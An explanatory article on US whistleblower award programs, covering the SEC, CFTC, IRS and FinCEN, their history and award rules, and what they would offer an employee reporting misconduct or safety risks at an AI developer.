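# Whistleblower awards for reporting wrongdoing at technology and AI companies, and the legal authority agencies need to pay them

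## What a whistleblower award is and how it differs from legal protection

A whistleblower award is money that a government pays to a person whose information leads to a successful enforcement case. Several US federal agencies pay these awards, usually as a percentage of what they collect from the wrongdoer. The best-known program belongs to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets and fundraising from investors. In the twelve months to September 2026, it received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). The largest award on the SEC's published list is $279 million, from May 2023. Employees of technology companies can claim awards on the same terms as anyone else. It is a newer and less settled question whether awards should also cover safety concerns inside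 AI developers, the companies that train advanced general-purpose models.

The section of the U.S. Code that created the SEC's program sets out the usual terms. A person volunteers original information, meaning information from her own knowledge or analysis that the agency did not already have from another source. If the SEC uses it to bring a case and wins more than $1 million in monetary sanctions (penalties, repaid profits and interest), it owes her between 10 and 30 percent of what it actually collects.

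A good deal hangs on that last word. One whistleblower helped SEC staff to understand a tangle of transactions, pointed them to witnesses and documents, and assisted with their subpoenas. The agency granted an award and paid nothing, since at the time of its final order it had collected nothing, as the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records. An award is therefore closer to a lawyer's contingency fee than to a wage or to compensation for harm. The informant does the work first, and most informants never see any money. (The odds are not quite as bad as 65 people against 26,000 tips suggests. In fiscal 2025 two individuals sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips, and an award often comes years after the tip that earned it.)

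### The agencies

Besides the SEC, seven federal bodies matter for reports about technology and AI companies.

- The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) polices the markets in futures and similar contracts. It had awarded more than $430 million since 2014 by June 2026, according to a CFTC release on Mondo Visione, and later that year it announced ten more awards worth over $150 million, as National Law Review's *CFTC Final Rule Establishes 30% Presumption for Some Whistleblower Awards* (2026) reports.
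- The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects federal taxes. Since 2007 its whistleblowers' information has helped it recover more than $8 billion, and it has paid them over $1.4 billion, by the count of the IRS (2026).
- The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the Treasury bureau that works against money laundering. It takes tips on laundering and sanctions violations but will pay no awards until it finishes a rule that it proposed in April 2026, according to FinCEN's *Whistleblower Program*. At the end of November the rule was still not final, as Legal 500's *AML Whistleblowers* (2026) notes.
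- The Justice Department prosecutes federal crimes and represents the government in civil fraud suits.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles, including those that software drives, and oversees recalls.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive and unfair business practices, among them false claims about products and misuse of personal data.
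- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive goods, including the most advanced AI chips.

### From informers' shares to fixed percentages

Paying informers is far older than any of these bodies. *Qui Tam* (Doyle, 2021), a history for the Congressional Research Service, begins in 695, when King Wihtred of Kent promised half the fine for working on the Sabbath to whoever reported it. Many later English statutes also rewarded informers, who abused them by digging up forgotten laws and threatening suits to extort settlements. In 1566, Elizabeth I had to issue a proclamation to protect informers from mobs. The first American Congresses still adopted the practice. A 1791 law on customs offenses gave half of every penalty to the person who made the seizure or first discovered the offense. In 1863, during the Civil War, Congress passed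 the False Claims Act, which let a private person sue those who defrauded the government and keep half of the recovery. Its sponsor, Senator Howard, called this "setting a rogue to catch a rogue." By 1942, the Attorney General wanted to abolish the private suits, complaining that some plaintiffs simply copied the government's own indictments. Congress instead cut the maximum share to 25 percent the next year. It raised the maximum to 30 percent in 1986, when 45 of the 100 largest defense contractors were under investigation for fraud.

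Tax informants, by contrast, could not bring their own lawsuits. The IRS's *History of the Whistleblower Program* recounts that a law of March 1867 let the Treasury pay whatever it thought necessary to detect tax cheats, and that Congress changed little in it until 1996, when it began funding the payments from the proceeds collected instead of appropriated funds. The Tax Relief and Health Care Act of 2006 then created a Whistleblower Office and set an award range of 15 to 30 percent for cases with more than $2 million at stake, according to the IRS's *Whistleblower Office at a glance*. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created similar programs at the SEC and CFTC, and laws of 2020 and 2022 strengthened FinCEN's. Over those years, Congress moved from letting officials choose award amounts toward setting percentages in statute.

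### Protection from retaliation

The section of the U.S. Code that creates the SEC's awards also bars employers from retaliating against whistleblowers, which is probably one reason people confuse the two. The protection lets a worker sue her employer in federal court if it fires, demotes or harasses her for reporting to the SEC. She can seek her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. She must generally sue within six years of the retaliation, or within three years of learning the relevant facts. The government pays the award, using money collected from violators.

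An award and a retaliation claim can each arise without the other. Suppose an accountant reports a fraud, her employer finds out and dismisses her, and the SEC never brings a case. She gets no award, but she can still sue over the dismissal. Suppose instead that she reports anonymously through a lawyer, as the statute permits, her employer never learns of it, and the SEC collects $20 million. She can expect a share of between $2 million and $6 million, and she has nothing to sue over. Protection is meant to limit the harm a whistleblower suffers for reporting, while an award can leave her better off than if she had kept quiet. Much of the disagreement about awards comes from that difference.

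The debate over AI whistleblowers has so far been mostly about protection. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign broad agreements not to criticize it, or else lose equity they had already earned. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), the episode persuaded employees and lawmakers that existing law had gaps. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. Awards were a less prominent issue, but Luskin reports in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers complained to the SEC's chair that the company's agreements forced workers to give up whistleblower compensation. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

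The bill in Luskin's title, still pending in Congress, would protect AI workers who report certain dangers as well as violations of law, but it would not pay them. Luskin says this is because Congress typically offers awards only when it passes overarching standards for an industry, which it has not done for AI. That is not quite accurate historically, since the tax law of 1867 and the False Claims Act were not industry standards in any ordinary sense. But the lack of AI standards does matter, because an award calculated as a percentage of a penalty requires a penalty, and there can be no penalty unless someone has broken a rule. Legal protection doesn't require a broken rule, so Congress can forbid a company to fire someone for reporting a danger even if the danger is legal.

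### Suing in the government's name

Under the False Claims Act, an informer can sue on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery. This is called a qui tam suit, and the private person who brings it is called the relator. According to Doyle, the relator notifies the government of the suit, and the government has 60 days to decide whether to take it over. If it declines, the relator can proceed alone and receive up to 30 percent of the recovery, while the cap is lower if the government takes over.

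A person who sends a tip to the SEC has no such control. If the staff do not act on the tip, she cannot sue the company in the agency's place and collect a share. If the SEC refuses her an award, she can appeal to a court, but she cannot appeal the amount of an award that falls within the statutory range.

Since the early 1970s, lower courts have consistently held that a law promising informers a share does not let them sue for it unless Congress explicitly creates that right. A 1943 Supreme Court footnote had suggested that the promise of a share was enough. Environmental campaigners tested that idea under an old statute on rivers and harbors that rewarded informers, and the lower courts rejected their suits. By Doyle's count, only two federal qui tam laws remain in use, the False Claims Act and a provision that protects Native Americans. Qui tam therefore helps a technology worker mainly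 when the government itself is the victim of the fraud, for instance when it buys software that does not do what the seller promised.

### Leniency, bug bounties and hotlines

Leniency rewards the wrongdoer and pays informants nothing. A company that reports its own misconduct early may face lighter charges or a smaller penalty. The SEC indicated in November 2026 that prompt self-reporting and swift repair can influence both, according to Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The distinction between leniency and an award is slightly less clear when the whistleblower took part in the misconduct. A criminal conviction related to the case rules out an SEC award, but lesser involvement only reduces it. The SEC reduced four awards in fiscal 2025 because the recipients had joined in the wrongdoing or profited from it. The agency can still charge a whistleblower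 it pays.

In a bug bounty program, the company itself offers to pay outside researchers who find security flaws in its products and report them privately, so that it can fix the flaws before someone exploits them. AI developers run these programs too, some of them for finding ways around a model's safeguards. The company writes the terms, usually excludes its own staff, and doesn't have to tell any agency what it learns. But unlike agencies that pay whistleblower awards, companies pay bounties for reports of a danger whether or not anyone has broken a law.

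A company's own complaint hotline normally pays nothing, but using it can affect an award. The SEC does not require whistleblowers to report internally first, though it may raise the award percentage for those who do. The information must reach the SEC, so an employee who tells only the hotline has no claim to an SEC award. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that she also cannot use the Dodd-Frank protection against retaliation, although other laws may protect her. By contrast, FinCEN's statute, as quoted in *FinCEN Proposes Rule To Increase Whistleblower Incentives* (McGlynn, 2026), allows information that a person gave to her own employer to count toward an award. FinCEN's proposed rule would make people in certain compliance and fiduciary roles wait 120 days, to give the company time to deal with the problem.

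### One employee, three facts

A hypothetical case shows where these distinctions begin to matter. An employee on the team that tests an AI developer's models before release has learned three things through her job. She took no part in any of them and has not yet told anyone outside the company.

(A) While raising money, the company misled investors by telling them that every model goes through a full set of safety tests before release. She knows it skipped many of those tests for its latest model.

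(B) A reseller of computer hardware sold advanced AI chips to a foreign buyer without the required export license. The reseller also supplies her employer, which is how she saw the shipping records, but her employer had nothing to do with the sale.

(C) A recent internal test shows that, with modest effort, a user can get around the model's safeguards and have it plan and carry out attacks on critical infrastructure. The company has made no false statement about this result, and the case assumes that no law requires it to disclose the result or hold the model back.

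Fact (C) resembles a hypothetical that Bullock and Arnold use, except that in theirs the company also misrepresents the test results in public. They judge it highly uncertain whether that company's conduct is unlawful. Here the falsehood is in (A) and the danger is in (C), so each can be considered separately. In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold also doubted that an employee fired for confidentially reporting such a danger to the government would have any legal recourse. California has since passed SB 53, which protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, so whether she has recourse now depends partly on where she works and what her job is.

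The case raises two questions. The first is whether anyone may pay her, which depends on award authority, the legal power of an agency to pay awards, including a lawful source of money for them. This question needs a separate answer for each fact because a different body of law governs each. The second is whether anyone should pay her. If the SEC collected $50 million over (A), a share of 10 to 30 percent would give her $5 million to $15 million. The same formula would give her nothing for (C), even if her report prevented a disaster, because there would be no penalty to share.

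## How a securities whistleblower earns an award and how it is calculated

If the SEC pursued the skipped safety tests in fact (A), the case would be a fairly ordinary one about misleading investors, and the tester's claim to a share would fall under Section 21F of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. That section, which Congress added in 2010, requires the SEC to pay a person who voluntarily provides original information that leads to a successful action with sanctions above $1 million. Congress defined some of those terms in the statute (*Securities whistleblower incentives and protection*) and left the rest to rules, which the SEC (2011) adopted a year later and has since amended. Many claims fail on these definitions. In fiscal 2025, the SEC granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275.

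### Speaking up before anyone asks

A report is voluntary only if the person makes it before an investigator asks her or her lawyer about the same subject. The investigator can be from the SEC, Congress, another federal authority, a state attorney general's office or one of the securities industry's self-regulatory bodies. An employee whom nobody has approached can therefore still volunteer after her company receives a subpoena. Someone who already has a legal duty to report the matter to the SEC is not volunteering.

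Going to journalists first is risky for this reason. In *John Doe v. SEC*, a man had spoken to the press and then cooperated with the SEC after its staff contacted him. He argued that his cooperation was voluntary in the ordinary sense of the word, and that withholding money from people who talk to the press raises First Amendment questions. The D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the SEC's definition and found that his constitutional objection rested on a false premise. But it set aside part of the denial because the SEC had given only cursory reasons for refusing to exempt him from its rules, according to a summary in the Yale Journal on Regulation. The SEC must now explain itself better, but the ruling does not require it to pay him. In August 2026 he asked for more time to seek Supreme Court review, as the Supreme Court's *Exhibits to Doe Application for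 Extension to File Cert* (2026) show.

### What the SEC did not already know

Original information can come from a whistleblower's independent knowledge. She need not have witnessed the misconduct, and something a colleague told her may qualify. Original information can also come from independent analysis, so outsiders can qualify too. For example, someone who has never worked at an AI developer might compare its published test results with its computing records and work out that the tests it described to investors could not have taken place. Every document she used could be public, as long as her analysis reveals something that is not generally known.

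A whistleblower earns no award for repeating a newspaper article, a court filing or a government report, unless they were a source for it. Information that the SEC already has from someone else doesn't earn an award either. When two employees know the same facts, the one who reports first therefore has an advantage, though the second may still have information to add.

### Starting a case or strengthening one

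Information counts as leading to a case if it is specific, credible and timely enough that the staff open an investigation, reopen a closed one, or start looking at different conduct within a current one. The resulting case must also be based at least partly on the conduct reported. If the staff are already investigating that conduct, the information must instead contribute significantly to the success of the case. Confirming what they had already found isn't enough.

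The SEC's report for fiscal 2025 describes awards for early and late help. One whistleblower received about $2 million for a tip that led the staff to open an investigation and alerted them to a possible ongoing fraud. In another case, several people shared about $12 million for helping the staff expand an investigation and the resulting charges. They met with enforcement staff many times, and some suffered hardship because they had reported.

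An accurate tip can also earn nothing, because the SEC denies claims when the information never reached the enforcement staff or when the staff did not use it. The whistleblower usually can't see what happened to her tip inside the agency. She can ask for the record behind a preliminary decision, but by then the case is over and it is too late to make the information more useful.

### Lawyers, auditors and compliance staff

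Congress barred awards to people convicted of a related crime and to people who learned the facts while employed by the Justice Department, a financial regulator or a law enforcement body. A whistleblower who knowingly lies to the SEC also loses her claim.

The more difficult exclusions concern people whom companies pay to find or handle misconduct. A lawyer generally cannot earn an award using privileged information, or information from representing a client, unless the rules of professional conduct allow the lawyer to disclose it. Auditors who learn of a client's violation during an audit that securities law requires are also largely excluded, as are compliance officers, internal auditors and outside firms that a company hires to investigate itself. Directors and executives are largely excluded too when they learn of the misconduct from someone else's report or through the company's compliance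 system, but an executive who discovers a fraud on her own can claim an award.

The SEC's rules lift the exclusion for compliance staff, internal auditors, executives and outside investigators in three situations. They can report for an award if they reasonably believe that disclosure is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. Otherwise, they must wait 120 days after telling the audit committee, the chief legal or compliance officer or a supervisor. The delay gives the company time to act on their work before the staff can profit from taking it to the government.

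The exclusion for compliance staff depends on a person's principal duties. It would not ordinarily cover an engineer who tests AI models, but it might cover a colleague whose main job is to check that the company keeps its regulatory commitments, even if both read the same test report.

### Reporting inside the company first

The SEC wrote its rules so that employees can report to their own company first without losing their place in line. If an employee reports to her company and then sends the same information to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her as having reported on the earlier date. For example, suppose she writes to the company's legal department on March 1, a colleague tips the SEC on April 10, and she sends her own tip on June 20. She counts as first because her tip is dated March 1. If she waits until July, she misses the 120-day deadline and loses the earlier date.

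She can also get credit for what the company finds when it investigates her complaint. If the company uncovers a much bigger fraud than the one she described and gives its results to the SEC, the SEC can treat those results as though they came from her, again only if she sends in her own information within the 120 days.

In May 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled against a woman who had complained to her employer but missed the deadline for reporting to the SEC (*Jane Doe v. SEC*, 2026). Her company passed the allegations to the government, and the SEC investigated and recovered a penalty before she submitted anything to it. She argued that her complaint had set these events in motion, which may well be true. But the court held that the SEC had not abused its discretion in refusing to waive the deadline, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whistleblower Who Reported Internally Loses Bid for SEC Award*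 (2026). The ruling is unsigned and unpublished, so it carries less weight as precedent than a full opinion would. The result is still harsh, and she might have avoided it by sending the SEC a copy of her complaint in time.

### From tip to final order

A whistleblower submits her tip on an SEC form, online or on paper, and declares under penalty of perjury that it is true to the best of her knowledge. To stay anonymous and still claim an award, she needs a lawyer, who checks her identity, keeps her signed form and submits the information without her name. She has to reveal her identity to the SEC before it pays her, but not to her employer or the public.

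Whistleblowers have to apply for an award separately from submitting a tip. When a case ends with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC posts a notice of covered action on its website, and anyone who thinks they contributed then has 90 calendar days to apply, according to the SEC's program page. The $1 million threshold is based on what the order requires defendants to pay, not on what the SEC has collected. Whistleblowers have to watch for the notice themselves, possibly years after sending the tip.

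SEC staff then review the application and issue a preliminary determination that recommends an award or a denial. The applicant has 60 days to contest it. If she does, the staff prepare a proposed final decision, and the SEC's commissioners can review it before it becomes final. Weak claims go through a shorter process, the preliminary summary disposition. In fiscal 2025 the staff issued 198 of these dispositions, 114 preliminary determinations that recommended denial, and 82 that recommended awards. The SEC can permanently bar a person who files three or more frivolous claims, and it barred five people that year.

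An applicant who loses has 30 days to appeal to a federal court of appeals. The court reviews whether the SEC followed the law, had evidence for its findings and gave adequate reasons, rather than deciding the claim afresh. It can send a poorly explained denial back to the SEC, as happened with part of John Doe's. An applicant should also raise every argument with the SEC first, which Jane Doe had not done for two of the arguments she brought to court.

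### Choosing the percentage

The SEC sets the whistleblower's share at between 10 and 30 percent. Under its rules, the share goes up with the significance of the information, the help the whistleblower and her lawyer gave the staff, and the value of the case to law enforcement. That value may be high if the fraud is still hurting investors, or if it happened partly abroad, where the staff would have trouble finding evidence on their own. Using the company's internal reporting system can also raise the share.

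Three things can lower a whistleblower's award: unreasonable delay in reporting, involvement in the misconduct, and interference with the company's internal reporting system. In fiscal 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards for delay, four for involvement, and none for interference. Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm, describes a July 2026 order that awarded about $1 million but withheld the maximum percentage because the whistleblower had waited too long.

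Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that it will pay the maximum award of 30 percent if that comes to no more than $5 million and none of the negative factors applies. It can still pay less if the whistleblower gave only limited help or if paying the maximum would be against the public interest. In June 2026 the CFTC proposed a provision modeled on the SEC's, and it has since issued a final rule.

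In a hypothetical case, a court orders a company to pay $20 million for fraud. The company is nearly bankrupt, and the SEC collects $12 million and expects little more. Two people qualify for awards. An engineer's tip led to the investigation, and an accountant who joined the company afterward supplied documents that helped prove the fraud. Both reported promptly, and neither took part in the fraud.

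The total award must be between $1.2 million and $3.6 million, which is 10 to 30 percent of the $12 million collected. The other $8 million in the court's order doesn't count because the SEC hasn't collected it. Because the maximum award is below $5 million, the presumption applies, and the SEC pays $3.6 million. If it gives the engineer 25 percent and the accountant 5 percent, she gets $3 million and he gets $600,000. His share can be below 10 percent because the legal minimum applies to their combined award. If the SEC later collects another $2 million, she gets another $500,000 and he gets another $100,000.

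A larger collection can lead to a smaller award, because the presumption stops applying once the maximum award exceeds $5 million, which happens at collections of about $16.7 million. If the company had paid the whole $20 million, the SEC could lawfully have paid the pair anything from $2 million to $6 million. They might then have received less than $3.6 million, even though the government would have collected $8 million more. Another SEC rule reduces this problem by barring the agency from lowering a percentage just because the award would be large.

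### Related cases, and where the money comes from

If a whistleblower's information leads to a successful SEC action, the whistleblower can also claim a share of what certain other authorities collect in a related action based on the same information. Related actions can include criminal cases brought by the Justice Department or a state attorney general. In August 2026 the law firm Pugsley Wood (2026) announced that a client would receive $3.5 million from an SEC case and a related prosecution. If prosecutors act but the SEC does not, the whistleblower receives no award under Section 21F.

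Awards come out of the Investor Protection Fund, which Congress created in the same section, so the SEC need not take them from the money it returns to defrauded investors. That money still counts toward the total used to calculate the award. The SEC returned about $731 million to investors in fiscal 2026, according to Legal 500.

The Fund gets its money from interest and from sanctions that the SEC collects and does not pass on to victims. Under a limit set by Congress, most such sanctions do not go into the Fund while its balance is above $300 million. That probably explains why the Fund took in essentially no new sanctions in fiscal 2025, which it began with $362 million. It earned about $16 million in interest and ended the year with $319 million. If the Fund cannot cover an award, the SEC must make up the difference from the sanctions it collected in the whistleblower's own case. Congress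 also barred the SEC from considering the Fund's balance when it sets an award.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

The annual totals in the table come from the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). The numbers of recipients come from *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) and *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). Each average is the annual total divided by the number of recipients.

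| Fiscal year (ends September 30) | Tips | People awarded | Total awarded | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 18,000 | 68 | about $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | about 25,000 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

The two individuals who sent so many of the 2025 tips had already sent nearly 7,000 in fiscal 2023 and over 14,000 of the 24,980 in fiscal 2024, according to Law360's *Evaluating the SEC’s Rising Whistleblower Denial Rate* (2025). Without their tips, the total was about 11,000 in both years, so they account for the apparent surge in 2024. The total rose to about 15,000 in 2025 even with their tips excluded. Lawyers for whistleblowers now say that AI is producing a surge of tips, according to Jarvis's *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound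 From 2025 Lows* (2026).

A few very large awards account for much of the movement in the dollar totals, which fell sharply and then partly recovered. The record $279 million award makes up nearly half of the 2023 total, and one case in 2024 brought its whistleblowers $98 million. The number of people who received awards varied much less, with 68 in 2023 and 65 in 2026.

In the first three months of fiscal 2026, the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August 10, Wang counted $88 million for 27 people, with nearly 90 percent of it going to three of them. The typical award was small, with fourteen people receiving less than $500,000, but the average was about $3.3 million, well above the 2025 average. Wang's headline called the average a historic low, which isn't right on those numbers.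 The SEC then granted more than half of the year's awards in its last seven weeks or so, based on the difference between Wang's count and the final figures.

Denials are the better evidence that the SEC has become stricter. By Law360's count, they made up roughly 58 percent of its final orders in 2022, 75 percent in 2023, 67 percent in 2024 and 83 percent in 2025 up to early September. In May and June 2025 the SEC issued 34 denials and no awards. A higher denial rate could simply mean that more people are filing bad claims, and the barred applicants show that some people do file them. But the SEC also changed its reasoning. In an order of May 5, 2025, it replaced what it called an "information-focused approach" with a "submission-focused interpretation" of its rules. Roughly, the SEC now looks at what the claimant herself submitted to it and when, rather than whether it received her information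 some other way. The claimants in that case had gone to the press first, and the SEC declined to waive the requirement for them.

The waiting periods for applying and for contesting a preliminary decision can total five months, and Congress set no deadline for the SEC to decide. The Fund's accounts give indirect evidence of the delay. In fiscal 2025 the SEC paid whistleblowers about $170 million from the Fund but granted only about $60 million in new awards, so most of the money must have gone to people whose awards were granted in earlier years. The 82 favorable preliminary determinations of fiscal 2025 may likewise have led to many of the awards in 2026. If so, the recovery began before 2026 and is weaker evidence that the agency's leaders changed their attitude toward awards.

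### What a change of policy can alter

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has argued that the program creates "perverse incentives," according to Jacobin's *Trump's SEC Is Moving to Silence Investor Whistleblowers* (2026), an article hostile to the agency's leadership. Even if a majority of commissioners agreed and wanted to pay as little as possible, they could not refuse the engineer and the accountant because they considered awards a bad idea. Nor could they offer the pair $500,000 out of $12 million, which is below the 10 percent minimum. Only Congress can lower that minimum or close the program.

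The commissioners could still change an award substantially within the range. On $12 million, moving from the maximum to the minimum would cost the two whistleblowers $2.4 million, and no court would review that choice. The commissioners would first have to deal with the presumption in favor of the maximum, which the SEC created by rule and can repeal by rule after asking for public comment. It has changed its award policy this way before. In 2022, under its previous chairman, Gary Gensler, the SEC proposed to pay for some cases that other agencies' award programs might also cover, and to consider an award's size only as a reason to increase it. Carlton Fields' *SEC Whistleblower Proposals Continue Reversal* quotes Commissioner Hester Peirce calling the proposals "an imprudent use of our resources," but the SEC adopted them.

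Stricter readings of the conditions can hurt a claimant more than a lower percentage, because someone who fails a condition gets nothing. The SEC can adopt a stricter reading in an individual order, as it did in May 2025, without rewriting a rule. It can also stop granting exemptions. The two Doe cases suggest that the courts are not a very strong check on this, since John Doe won a better explanation and Jane Doe won nothing.

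The SEC probably influences awards most through a decision made outside the whistleblower program, which is whether to bring a case at all, since nobody can earn an award without one. It filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, down from 784 in 2023, and obtained $1.095 billion in sanctions, or about $860 million without the amount that a court treated as already satisfied in another case. If whistleblowers had contributed to every one of those cases, and the SEC collected all $860 million and always paid the maximum, the awards would total about $258 million, less than half of what it awarded in 2023. Related prosecutions could add to that total, and older cases will keep producing awards for some years. But a whistleblower who reports today depends on which cases the SEC chooses to bring, and the 10 percent minimum award does not affect that choice.

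## Awards an agency must pay and awards it may pay

The SEC must pay at least 10 percent to a whistleblower who meets the conditions. This award is mandatory because Congress wrote that the agency "shall pay" it. Where Congress wrote "may pay," the award is discretionary, and the agency can use a whistleblower's information, collect the penalty and pay her nothing, even if she met every condition.

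The distinction between required and optional awards is a little less clear in practice, because Congress also gave the SEC discretion over "whether, to whom, or in what amount" to make awards. FinCEN's proposed rule uses the same words. But the SEC still has to pay at least the minimum to anyone who meets the conditions. The minimum matters about as much as the duty to pay, because an agency that must pay "up to" some percentage could meet its obligation with a token sum.

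The difference matters most to someone who has not yet reported. Suppose an analyst at a bank has evidence of money laundering. She expects that reporting it would cost her $500,000 in lost earnings, and she sees a one in five chance that the government collects $40 million as a result. A mandatory award of 10 to 30 percent would pay her at least $4 million if the case succeeds, so its expected value is at least $800,000. If the award is discretionary, she also has to guess whether officials will choose to pay her years from now, perhaps under another president. If she thinks that is as likely as not, the expected value of the same $4 million falls to $400,000, and she would do better to keep quiet. Most people would want much better odds than either award offers. According to FinCEN's proposed rule, *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026), whistleblowers' lawyers routinely work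 for a share of the award. They have to make a similar guess, so an unpredictable award also makes it harder to find a lawyer.

### The SEC's old bounty

The SEC ran a discretionary program for more than twenty years before the current one. After the stock market crash of October 1987, Congress let it pay bounties to people who reported insider trading, which is roughly the use of confidential information to trade shares in breach of a duty. A bounty could not exceed 10 percent of the civil penalty recovered. The SEC alone decided whether to pay. Under its rules, officials could not promise a bounty, and courts could not review the decision.

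Between 1989 and early 2010, the SEC paid five people a total of $159,537, according to its Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of the SEC's Bounty Program* (2010). One of them received nearly two-thirds of the money, for information that led to three cases. The smallest payment was $3,500.

The SEC seldom paid awards, but every payment it made was at the 10 percent maximum. In fiscal 2005 through 2009 it brought 241 insider-trading cases and approved four payments. Over about the same period it received some 30 other applications that it neither granted nor denied, and it never told the applicants what had happened to their applications. Many applications were poor, though. One contained little more than the observation that a company's share price had doubled before good news came out.

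The inspector general mainly blamed the program's obscurity. Some enforcement staff who had received applications knew nothing about the program. The agency's discretion over awards probably made this worse, since lawyers have little reason to advertise for clients when nobody can say whether the agency will pay.

The bounty also covered only insider trading, so anyone who exposed a Ponzi scheme like Bernard Madoff's had no claim to one. The inspector general's review grew out of the SEC's failure to catch Madoff. In March 2009 the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, told Congress that the main reward for a whistleblower was "the good feeling you get of having done something important."

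The SEC awarded less in fiscal 2025 than in any other recent year, but still more than 370 times what the bounty had paid in two decades. Because Congress changed the scope, the percentages and the duty to pay together in 2010, this comparison can't show how much each change mattered.

### The IRS before and after 2006

The IRS offers a better comparison, because Congress kept the old discretionary award when it added a mandatory one.

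Under the old system the IRS set the percentages itself. It paid 15 percent if the information led directly to the recovery, 10 percent if it led there indirectly, and 1 percent if it merely prompted an investigation. These figures come from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *The Informants' Rewards Program Needs More Centralized Management Oversight* (2006), which also gives a cap of $2 million unless the IRS made a special agreement. (Accounting Today's *Changes Coming for Tax Informant Reward Program* puts the cap at $10 million. Both may be right, since the IRS's own history says that the limit depended on when a person filed.)

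From fiscal 2001 through 2005, the IRS paid informants $27.3 million, or 10.9 percent of the taxes, fines and penalties it recovered with their help. It paid nothing on the interest it collected, and including that interest lowers the share to about 8 percent. Informants waited more than seven and a half years on average. In about a third of a sample of 22 paid claims, the inspector general could not determine why the IRS had chosen the percentage it paid. Informants who disagreed with a decision had almost no recourse because, according to the IRS, the courts uniformly found such decisions essentially unreviewable. IRS procedures also barred employees from soliciting information in exchange for a reward.

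In 2006 Congress kept this award as section 7623(a) of the tax code and added section 7623(b), the 15 to 30 percent award for cases with more than $2 million in dispute. The IRS must generally pay it if the whistleblower's information contributed substantially to the case. If the taxpayer is an individual, section 7623(b) applies only if their gross income exceeded $200,000 in at least one of the years at issue. The share can be lower if the information came mainly from certain public sources, or if the whistleblower planned the tax evasion. A whistleblower who disagrees with the decision can appeal to the Tax Court.

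The IRS now makes both kinds of award. In fiscal 2024 it made 21 mandatory awards worth $120.5 million and 84 discretionary ones worth $3.0 million, according to the IRS Whistleblower Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The mandatory awards averaged about $5.7 million and the discretionary ones about $36,000. Most of that gap reflects the size of the cases, since small ones cannot qualify for a mandatory award. Shares of collections are a fairer comparison, at 26.3 percent for the mandatory awards and 17.4 percent for the discretionary ones. The duty to pay may not explain all of that difference, because large cases may attract better-prepared informants. The discretionary award still has some use, because it lets the IRS pay people whose cases are too small for section 7623(b).

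In fiscal 2005 the IRS paid 169 rewards totaling $7.6 million, by Accounting Today's count. In fiscal 2024 it paid 105 awards totaling $123.5 million, about sixteen times as much before adjusting for inflation.

In fiscal 2012, six years after the new law, nearly all the awards the IRS paid on large claims still came under the old one, according to the Journal of Accountancy. By the end of fiscal 2021, the agency had made more than 2,500 awards worth over $1.05 billion since 2007, Federal News Network reported. Yearly totals varied widely, from a peak of $312 million in 2018 to about half the $70 million yearly average in 2021.

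A mandatory award from the IRS can still arrive late and somewhat reduced. The agency pays only after the taxpayer has run out of appeals and can no longer claim a refund. By contrast, a new fraud program at the Justice Department (2026) pays an up-front award for tips that lead to criminal charges. Automatic budget cuts under a 2011 law also reduce tax whistleblowers' awards. In fiscal 2024 they took 5.7 percent off each award, about $7 million in total, so a whistleblower due the 15 percent minimum received a little over 14 percent.

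### Three versions of the money-laundering award

Congress rewrote the award for reports of money laundering twice in two years. Under the earlier law, which LegalFix's *§ 5323. Rewards for informants* reproduces, the Treasury could pay an informant if it recovered more than $50,000. The award could not exceed 25 percent of the recovery or $150,000, whichever was less, so the maximum stopped rising once a recovery reached $600,000. Banks that launder money can pay penalties hundreds of times larger than that amount. FinCEN describes whistleblower activity under this law as "de minimis" but does not say how many awards were paid.

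The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, removed the dollar cap and raised the maximum award to 30 percent in cases with sanctions above $1 million. But Congress set no minimum and made every payment depend on a separate appropriation. The definition in Justia's *§5323. Whistleblower incentives and protections* (2020) also excluded forfeited assets, restitution and victim compensation from what counted toward an award. That exclusion can greatly reduce an award, because prosecutors in laundering cases often seize assets.

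In December 2022, Congress fixed the first two defects by setting a minimum award of 10 percent and creating a dedicated fund, the Financial Integrity Fund. Penalties go into the fund, and the Treasury can pay awards from it without a new appropriation. Congress also extended the program to violations of US economic sanctions. The one exception to the minimum is that the Treasury may pay less on a related case if another award program might also pay for it, according to vLex's *31 U.S.C. § 5323 Whistleblower Incentives and Protections*.

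The bank analyst's award in the $40 million case depends heavily on the law's wording. Before 2021 she could have received at most $150,000. Under the 2020 law she might have received anything from a token sum to $12 million, if Congress had appropriated the money. Since the 2022 amendment she has been entitled to between $4 million and $12 million, if the full $40 million is in penalties that count toward an award.

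### Waiting for the rules

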